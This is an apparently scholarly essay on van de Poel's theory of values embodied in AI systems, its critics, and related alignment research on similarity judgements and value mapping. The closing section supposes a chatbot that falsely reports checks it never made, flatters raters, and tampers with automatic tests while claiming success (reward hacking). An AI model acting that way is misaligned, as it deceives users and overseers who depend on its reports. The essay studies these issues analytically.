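Van de Poel draws two tentative lessons. The first is that people must keep monitoring the values an AI system realizes and keep redesigning it, because the system acquires many of its features in operation. Artificial agents could do some of the monitoring, but he wants human oversight as well. He admits this is something of a paradox, because autonomous systems seem to need less human intervention than older technology. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023) he adds that a system could store earlier versions of itself, so that people can restore one if the system loses a value.

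The second lesson is that designers should consider building values into technical norms and not only into artificial agents. Much research had gone into enabling individual machines to reason morally, and van de Poel thought it largely neglected the rest of the system. He suggests making some norms impossible for the system to change. In the hiring example, the firm could let the program learn freely what makes a good trainee but prevent it from changing the coded check. This is probably easier than teaching the program about justice, though the check protects only against the kind of unfairness its designers anticipated.

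### Harm that nobody intended

Van de Poel raises a difficult case for his own account. A recommender system chooses what to show people next, such as videos or news. Suppose its designers want to serve their customers, but the system regularly draws people into filter bubbles, where they mostly see what they already agree with. The system then contributes to untruth and lack of respect. His definition implies that it does not embody these disvalues, because nobody designed it for them. Van de Poel concedes that this might seem mistaken.

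Van de Poel keeps the reference to intentions because he thinks the bread knife would otherwise embody killing. People can misuse almost anything, so artifacts would embody far too many values. For unintended harms, he argues that designers and users eventually acquire a duty to redesign a system that keeps doing harm. He quotes Winner's remark that unintended consequences usually "are not not intended", and argues that at some point not intending a harm is no longer enough. On this view, the recommender fails to embody certain positive values, such as respect, but does not embody the corresponding disvalues.

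This is sensible advice for the company but a weak answer to the question about the system. A bread knife also fails to embody respect. The recommender differs from the knife because it does harm when people use it properly, while the knife kills only when someone misuses it. Van de Poel already has a notion of proper use, and he could have said that an artifact embodies a disvalue if proper use regularly brings it about. That definition would exclude the knife without considering the designers' intentions. It would also imply that petrol cars embody pollution, which van de Poel and Kroes treat as an unintended result of design, but many people would accept that implication.

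The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes leaving designers' intentions out of the account. Klenk objects that the 2014 definition depends on intentions, which are hard to discover. A designer may choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and people cannot tell which from the finished object. Under the definition, two physically identical copies could also embody different values if their makers had different aims. Klenk also argues that the definition fixes an artifact's values when it is created, so they cannot change when people find new uses for it.

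Van de Poel's 2020 paper answers the point about change by treating an artifact as a physical structure together with a plan for using it. Users who develop a new plan and pass it on to others have redesigned the artifact, and it may then embody new values. But this makes intentions harder to discover, since an inspector may have to ask the users as well as the designers.

Klenk's alternative relies on affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for someone in given circumstances. A chair makes sitting possible, though perhaps not for a small child. On this account, an artifact embodies a value if there is reason to respond positively to an action it makes possible, and a disvalue if there is reason to respond negatively. An AK-47 rifle embodies a disvalue because it makes killing easy, whatever its designer intended.

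The worry about attributing too many values to artifacts arises again here, because even a spoon affords killing to someone persistent enough. Klenk replies that inspectors should consider how many people would gain the ability, how likely they would be to succeed, and how normal the circumstances are. This answer works for spoons but less well for bread knives, which almost anyone could use to kill in an ordinary kitchen. Klenk accepts that there is little hope of defining "normal" and "relevant" without further value judgements.

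Klenk's account does not fit the recommender neatly either. Klenk describes an affordance as making an outcome more likely for someone who aims at it, and hardly anyone opens a video app to end up in a filter bubble. Klenk could say that the app affords hours of agreeable videos, but the filter bubble would then be a side effect of what the app affords. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, shares Klenk's doubts about intentions but finds Klenk's alternative insufficient, and wants to grade affordances by their force. This seems closer to what is wrong with the recommender, which steers people towards more of the same rather than merely allowing them to keep watching.

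A test that ignores intentions has a clear advantage for the inspector van de Poel began with. If disvalues have to be intended, a company can avoid an unfavourable verdict by not thinking about the harm its product might do. Van de Poel's duty to redesign is meant to close this gap, but it arises only after the harm has become systematic. Intentions still help in deciding whether the designers' work or the users' behaviour needs to change.

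### Are values things that designers can insert?

A 2023 article in *AI & Society* rejects the idea of embedding values in AI. It distinguishes two meanings of "AI". If AI means programs and machines, it cannot contain values, because values are social and code is not. If AI means a sociotechnical system, people attribute values to it and keep reinterpreting them. On this view, technology and society shape each other, which scholars call co-production, so a value is not a fixed thing that an engineer can insert.

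The article cites a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of an advertisement for jobs in science and technology. The advertisement was meant to be neutral between men and women, but a social network showed it to fewer women. Advertisers competing to reach young women had bid up the price, and the algorithm looked for cheaper places to show the advertisement. A search of the code for a bias against women would not have found one. The critics think van de Poel's talk of embedding encourages this sort of search, and that he is unclear about whether he means the code or the whole system.

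This part of the criticism is unfair to Van de Poel. He defines an AI system as one that includes people and institutions, and he warns against concentrating on artificial agents alone. He could describe the auction as an institution and the advertisers as human agents, and recommend changing the auction's rules.

A second example is harder for van de Poel to handle. Suppose the designers of Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system, built it to defend Israeli lives, and Hamas then finds a way to get its rockets through. The critics ask whether the system has disembodied the value. By van de Poel's definition it has not, because disembodying happens when an agent adapts itself, and here only the attackers changed. He could say that the system still embodies the value but no longer realizes it. But if the new kind of attack becomes usual, the system no longer protects people under normal circumstances,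 and his account has no rule for when unusual circumstances become normal.

Van de Poel's feedback loops partly address the point about co-production, because designers can revise their intended values after seeing what a system does. He also expects some values to become important only over time. In *Understanding technology-induced value change* (2022), which summarises a paper he wrote with Olya Kudina, he gives explainability as an example of a new value that people articulated because machine learning is opaque.

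The loops show less clearly how the meaning of a value already on the list can change. The critics mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned racist language from Twitter users within a day, and argue that it gave the word "racism" a new meaning. For practical reasons, an inspector who uses van de Poel's definition has to settle on one meaning of fairness or racism before checking a system against it, but can choose a different meaning later.

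The two sides also disagree about what a value is, and redesign would not resolve that disagreement. The critics take values to be what people consider important. Van de Poel thinks people can value the wrong things and fail to value the right ones, so for him a value depends on what there is good reason to value. If everyone at the accounting firm came to regard favouring one college as fair, he could still say they were mistaken.

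## Reception and bearing on machine-learning alignment, 2020 to 2026

By April 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had recorded 185 citations of van de Poel's 2020 paper and 15 of Peterson's 2019 paper.

The works that engage most closely with van de Poel's definition, such as Swoboda and Lauwaert's article and the critique of "embedding" in *AI & Society*, belong to philosophy and technology studies. Van de Poel's paper also reached people who work on AI ethics in practice. Pedeferri (2021) summarised it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*. That institute and the Delft Design for Values Institute (2023) later held a round table on value alignment for more than fifty researchers, policymakers and industry professionals. One of the propositions for discussion was that value sensitive design, which is closely related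 to van de Poel's own approach, gives alignment a clear concept of value to aim at. Another was that there is no reliable way to measure whether an AI system has been aligned with a given value.

Computer scientists have also used van de Poel's paper. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers, most of which they found by searching a database for computer science publications up to November 2023. They sorted passages from the papers into six themes, and van de Poel's paper supplied the second-most passages on how humans and artificial agents work together. The reviewers draw on his point that agents can gain or lose values as they adapt, and conclude that developers must keep assessing alignment for as long as a system runs.

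The review also cites him for the claim that agents may start with embedded values "even if it was not the designer's intention". This is hard to reconcile with his definition, under which a system embodies only values that people designed it for. Some of his readers seem to have kept his vocabulary but dropped the requirement of design intent, the condition that caused him the most difficulty.

Peterson's paper appears in the same review only once, in a list of works that discuss the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. Elsewhere in the review, McKinlay and colleagues complain that utility functions often fail to capture what people want and call for research into alternatives, though Peterson's paper proposes one. The clearest use of his work by someone else is Helliwell's argument about art, which relies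 on the moderate value alignment thesis but not on the geometry.

### Whose values?

Alignment researchers who want a philosophical reference can also cite Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which directly follows van de Poel's paper in the September 2020 issue of *Minds and Machines*. Technical work still cites Gabriel's paper, for example *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026).

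Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system might align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Suppose the owner of the coffee-making robot asks for a fourth cup at five in the afternoon to finish some work. The instruction is to make coffee, and the intention is to stay awake. The owner's past behaviour reveals a preference for coffee every afternoon. If the owner knew more about sleep, they might prefer tea, which would be their ideal preference. An early night might be in the owner's interest whatever they prefer. Values can involve other people, for instance if the last of the coffee belongs to a flatmate.

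People disagree about values, so Gabriel thinks theorists should look for fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than try to find the true moral principles.

Peterson also wants to avoid settling which moral theory is true, but he averages many people's opinions to produce a single map. The 2020 map averaged the answers of engineering students at one university in Texas. A villager living next to a launchpad could reasonably ask why those students' sense of similarity should decide which principle applies. Surveying more people would make the average more representative, but it would not explain why averaging is a fair way to settle a moral disagreement.

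An inspector can use van de Poel's definition to determine whether a system embodies a value, but the definition similarly leaves open who should have chosen that value. He does hold that people can value the wrong things, so designers cannot make a value worth having just by choosing it. Gabriel would reply that an AI system can only be aligned with somebody's beliefs about value, and that people need a fair way to decide whose.

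### From representing values to measuring alignment

Peterson then worked with Gärdenfors, whose theory of conceptual spaces he had already used. *How to measure value alignment in AI* (2023), which they wrote together, uses conceptual spaces to estimate how well an AI system is aligned. Judging one system to be better aligned than another requires some kind of measure.

The driverless buses can illustrate a choice that anyone defining a geometric measure has to make. Suppose the residents again place the bus case at (3.5, 1.5), and two AI systems place it elsewhere. The figures are invented, and Peterson and Gärdenfors do not use them.

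| Who places the case | Position | Distance from residents' position | Principle that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | (3.5, 1.5) | 0 | Cost-benefit |
| System A | (3.7, 2.0) | 0.54 | Precaution |
| System B | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.00 | Cost-benefit |

System A places the case almost where the residents do, but it applies a different principle because the case lies near the border between two principles. System B places the case quite differently but still applies the residents' principle. A would score better on a measure based on distance, and B on one based on regions. Someone who only cares about the decision on buses should probably prefer B. But if the systems will judge many other cases, A's better similarity judgements may matter more.

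### Machine learning from similarity judgements

Machine-learning researchers also came to use similarity, but they started from the representations that programs form, the internal patterns that make a program treat some things as alike and others as different.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that a machine can misread people's values if it does not share their concepts. They analyse this problem for machines that use inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the coffee robot's owner has never heard of decaffeinated coffee and drinks tea every evening. If the robot assumes the owner considered decaf and rejected it, it may conclude that the owner dislikes the taste of coffee. Rane and colleagues propose that machines infer a person's concepts and values together.

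Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a human-like sense of similarity helps a machine learn which actions people consider moral. They used a multi-armed bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and receives a reward after each choice. The agent chose from fifty actions, ten of which were available in each round, and more moral actions tended to bring higher rewards.

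The agent also had a table of how similar the actions were. Two of the actions were stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and refusing to pay for a taxi ride. If these are listed as similar, an agent that gets a low reward for the theft will also expect a low reward for cheating the driver, and needn't try it to find out.

In the first experiment the actions were only numbers. Wynn and colleagues gave each one a random morality score *m* between −3 and 3 and defined the similarity of two actions as

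similarity = 6 − |*m*₁ − *m*₂|

Two equally moral actions therefore had a similarity of 6, and the best and worst possible actions had a similarity of 0. The experimenters then made the table less accurate by replacing the scores behind it with random ones for some number of actions, from none to all fifty. Over more than 2,300 runs, agents with a less accurate table earned less and took more immoral actions while learning. With a bad enough table, an agent did worse than one that ignored similarity.

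The second experiment used written descriptions of actions, adapted from a set of examples about justice. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was, and two hundred others rated how similar the actions were, giving more than twenty ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. The experimenters corrupted the table of human similarity ratings in the same way. They also replaced it with tables made by language models, to see whether models whose similarity ratings were closer to people's produced better agents.

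The table below shows how strongly an agent's results correlated with the accuracy of its similarity table, where 1 or −1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no correlation.

| Source of the similarity table | Correlation with average reward | Correlation with immoral actions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scores, support vector regression | 0.75 | −0.80 |
| Simulated scores, kernel regression | 0.71 | −0.75 |
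| Simulated scores, Gaussian process regression | 0.65 | −0.70 |
| Human ratings, deliberately spoiled | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| Language models | 0.24 | −0.31 |

The high correlations in the simulation are not surprising, because the experimenters calculated similarity from the same scores that set the rewards, so an accurate similarity table already contained much of the information the agent had to learn. The results for the language models are a better guide to practice, and they show only a weak relationship. GPT-3.5 Turbo's similarity judgements matched people's rather poorly, but an agent using them still did well. The table of people's own judgements did lead to better results than any language model's, so human similarity judgements seem to contain useful information about morality.

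This is some support for Peterson's approach, but the study differs from it in important ways. Participants rated the actions' similarity, not their moral similarity. The agent also learned from a numerical reward for each action, the kind of number Peterson wanted engineers to be able to do without. And Wynn and colleagues use similarity to learn a reward function faster, while Peterson uses it to decide which principle governs a case.

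The study also bears on Peterson's suggestion that computers might one day make the comparisons. The most human-like model, GPT-4, had a correlation of only 0.40 with people's similarity ratings, which is far too low for a machine that would use small distances to choose between principles. But GPT-4 is an old model, and the experimenters asked it how "related" two actions were, a slightly different question from the one they asked people.

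Wynn and colleagues cite Gabriel and Ghazavi's chapter on alignment, but neither Martin Peterson nor Gärdenfors. The Peterson in their references is J. C. Peterson, who works on how neural networks represent images.

### Comparing whole structures of values

By 2026 some researchers were comparing how models rank many values at once, as well as their individual judgements. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* that two systems can give similar answers to separate moral questions and still have different priorities when values conflict.

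They wrote 140 moral statements and asked 35 people to sort them into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column had a fixed number of places, with only eight in the top one, so nobody could give everything high priority. Twelve language models from four families ranked the same statements, and a program put their rankings into the same columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperature settings, which control how random its answers are, producing 240 rankings in total.

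The people's rankings fell into three broad viewpoints, which Zheng and colleagues named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability. These viewpoints gave each statement a position on a three-dimensional human map. The researchers then made a map for each model. They rotated the human map to see how closely it could fit the model's, and checked whether statements far apart on one map were also far apart on the other.

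The model families differed considerably. A model could match the human map well overall and still distort one part of it, such as a group of related values. Changing the wording of the request noticeably changed the results, which is a problem for anyone trying to infer a stable set of values from a model.

Zheng and colleagues built the human map and the model maps from different kinds of variation. The human map shows how 35 people from 22 countries disagree. A model's map depends on how its ten rankings differ, which may partly reflect chance. If the rankings hardly vary, there isn't enough information for a map and they leave the score undefined, so a model with perfectly firm priorities could get no score. For such cases, they provide a simpler comparison based on the model's average ranking.

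Their discussion of related work doesn't mention Peterson or Gärdenfors, although they too place moral content in a space and compare distances. The points in their space are general statements, whereas Peterson uses concrete cases. The finding about local distortions also matters for Peterson's method, because a single measure of how well a machine's map fits people's could hide errors around the border that decides a case.

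### Van de Poel's case for meta-values

Van de Poel turned to the problem of control, while Peterson worked on measurement. In a 2023 chapter, van de Poel traces unintended consequences to three causes. Developers may take too little care to look ahead, or they may be unable to foresee an effect however careful they are. The third cause, which he calls indeterminacy, is that an effect may not be settled yet because it depends on choices people have still to make or on how a system will adapt.

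Designing for values such as fairness helps with carelessness but does much less about the other two causes. An adaptive AI system is especially likely to develop in ways nobody could have predicted. Van de Poel adds that if people could predict how a system would develop, it would not need to learn.

Some researchers in machine ethics want to give machines moral abilities so that they keep their own development within bounds. Van de Poel objects that nobody yet knows how to build such abilities, partly because nobody fully understands what human moral abilities consist of. He also expects the attempt to backfire. Engineers who try to control more of a system's surroundings usually make the system more complex and its parts more dependent on one another, which leaves it more vulnerable to surprises.

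Peterson's machine is a modest example of what van de Poel has in mind. It would sort cases by similarity without needing a full moral understanding, so the first objection has less force against it. The second objection still applies, since a moral map added to a self-driving car is another component that can go wrong, and people who trust the map may watch the car less closely.

Van de Poel's own answer is a set of meta-values, which govern how a system may change rather than what it does in a particular case. His candidates include reversibility, transparency, accountability and adaptability. A court might want an AI system to explain its decision about a defendant, which is transparency in the ordinary sense. As a meta-value, transparency requires that people can find out how and why the system came to decide differently than it did last year. He wants designers to build these values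 in as hard constraints, like the unchangeable norms he suggested in 2020.

He leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off the list, even though nobody is likely to want an unfair or harmful system. What counts as fair or harmful depends on the context and may change, so he would rather let people revise those values than make them permanent. This is sensible, but it limits what meta-values can do. They let people return a system to an earlier version, but people still need some idea of fairness to know that the current version is worse.

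Van de Poel also defends some unpredictability when it comes from people. Engineers often try to design it out, as with a chainsaw that runs only while the user presses two controls, a design he agrees with. For AI systems, he wants to leave more room for people to step in, use a system in their own way and adapt it to new values, even if this allows some misuse. He regards introducing AI as an experiment on society, which people should run responsibly because they cannot know all the results in advance.

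### Does a trained language model embody a value?

Van de Poel wrote his 2020 paper before chatbots came into wide use. The following example, which is not his, applies his definition to them. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to be honest. The chatbot embodies honesty if the company designed it for honesty and people who use it properly get honest answers because of that design.

A language model can arguably be designed for a value even though no programmer writes its answers. Van de Poel holds that an agent that picks up values from its surroundings embodies none of them at first. But a company that trains its chatbot on human feedback and tells the raters to favour honest answers has chosen those surroundings to promote honesty. The case is stronger if the company writes down the values it wants in a document, often called a constitution, and trains the model on it. It seems reasonable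 to count this as design for a value, much like an engineer's drawings for a dike. The document also makes the designers' intentions easier to discover, and Klenk thought the difficulty of discovering them was a weakness of van de Poel's account.

A constitution shows what the company intended, but not whether people get honest answers. A dike serves one purpose in one place, while people use a chatbot for almost anything. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* points out that nobody can list all the uses and outputs of a general-purpose model, so nobody can fully align it. Wynn and colleagues, summarising earlier research, warn that many alignment methods seem to work only superficially. The model gives fewer openly objectionable answers, but its biases remain and come back with continued use.

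A chatbot might answer factual questions honestly but, after several hours of work on a spreadsheet, report checks that it never made. Under van de Poel's definition, if such long tasks are a normal use of the chatbot, it does not embody honesty, even if it passes every test that resembles its training. The company could instead claim only that the chatbot embodies honesty in answering short factual questions, which would be more informative for customers but less appealing in advertising.

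The requirement that people get honest answers *because of* the design is the hardest to check. Raters may like answers that sound confident and agree with them. If such answers are usually true, a model can learn to please people and still give honest answers most of the time, like the car that was safe only because it had a weak engine. In most tests it would give the same answers as an honest model, so an inspector could tell them apart only by asking questions to which the pleasing answer is false.

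Later training can also undo earlier work. If the company trains its honest chatbot further on programming tasks and rewards it whenever its program passes an automatic test, the chatbot could learn to pass by tampering with the test and saying that everything works. McKinlay and colleagues report that researchers regularly raise this concern, which they call reward hacking.

It is less clear whether the chatbot has then disembodied honesty. Van de Poel had in mind agents that change without human interference, but the company's engineers ran the training and chose the reward. Still, they did not choose dishonesty. The model became dishonest by adapting to the reward, so the word still seems to fit. Either way, the company needs to test for honesty after every round of training, including rounds unrelated to it.

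The company could also follow van de Poel's advice by building protection outside the model, such as a separate program that prevents the chatbot from changing the tests. Reversibility, one of his meta-values, should be fairly easy to achieve if the company keeps old versions of the model, though not for copies that other people have already downloaded. Transparency, another meta-value, is harder because comparing two versions may show that the newer one lies more often without showing which part of the training caused this.
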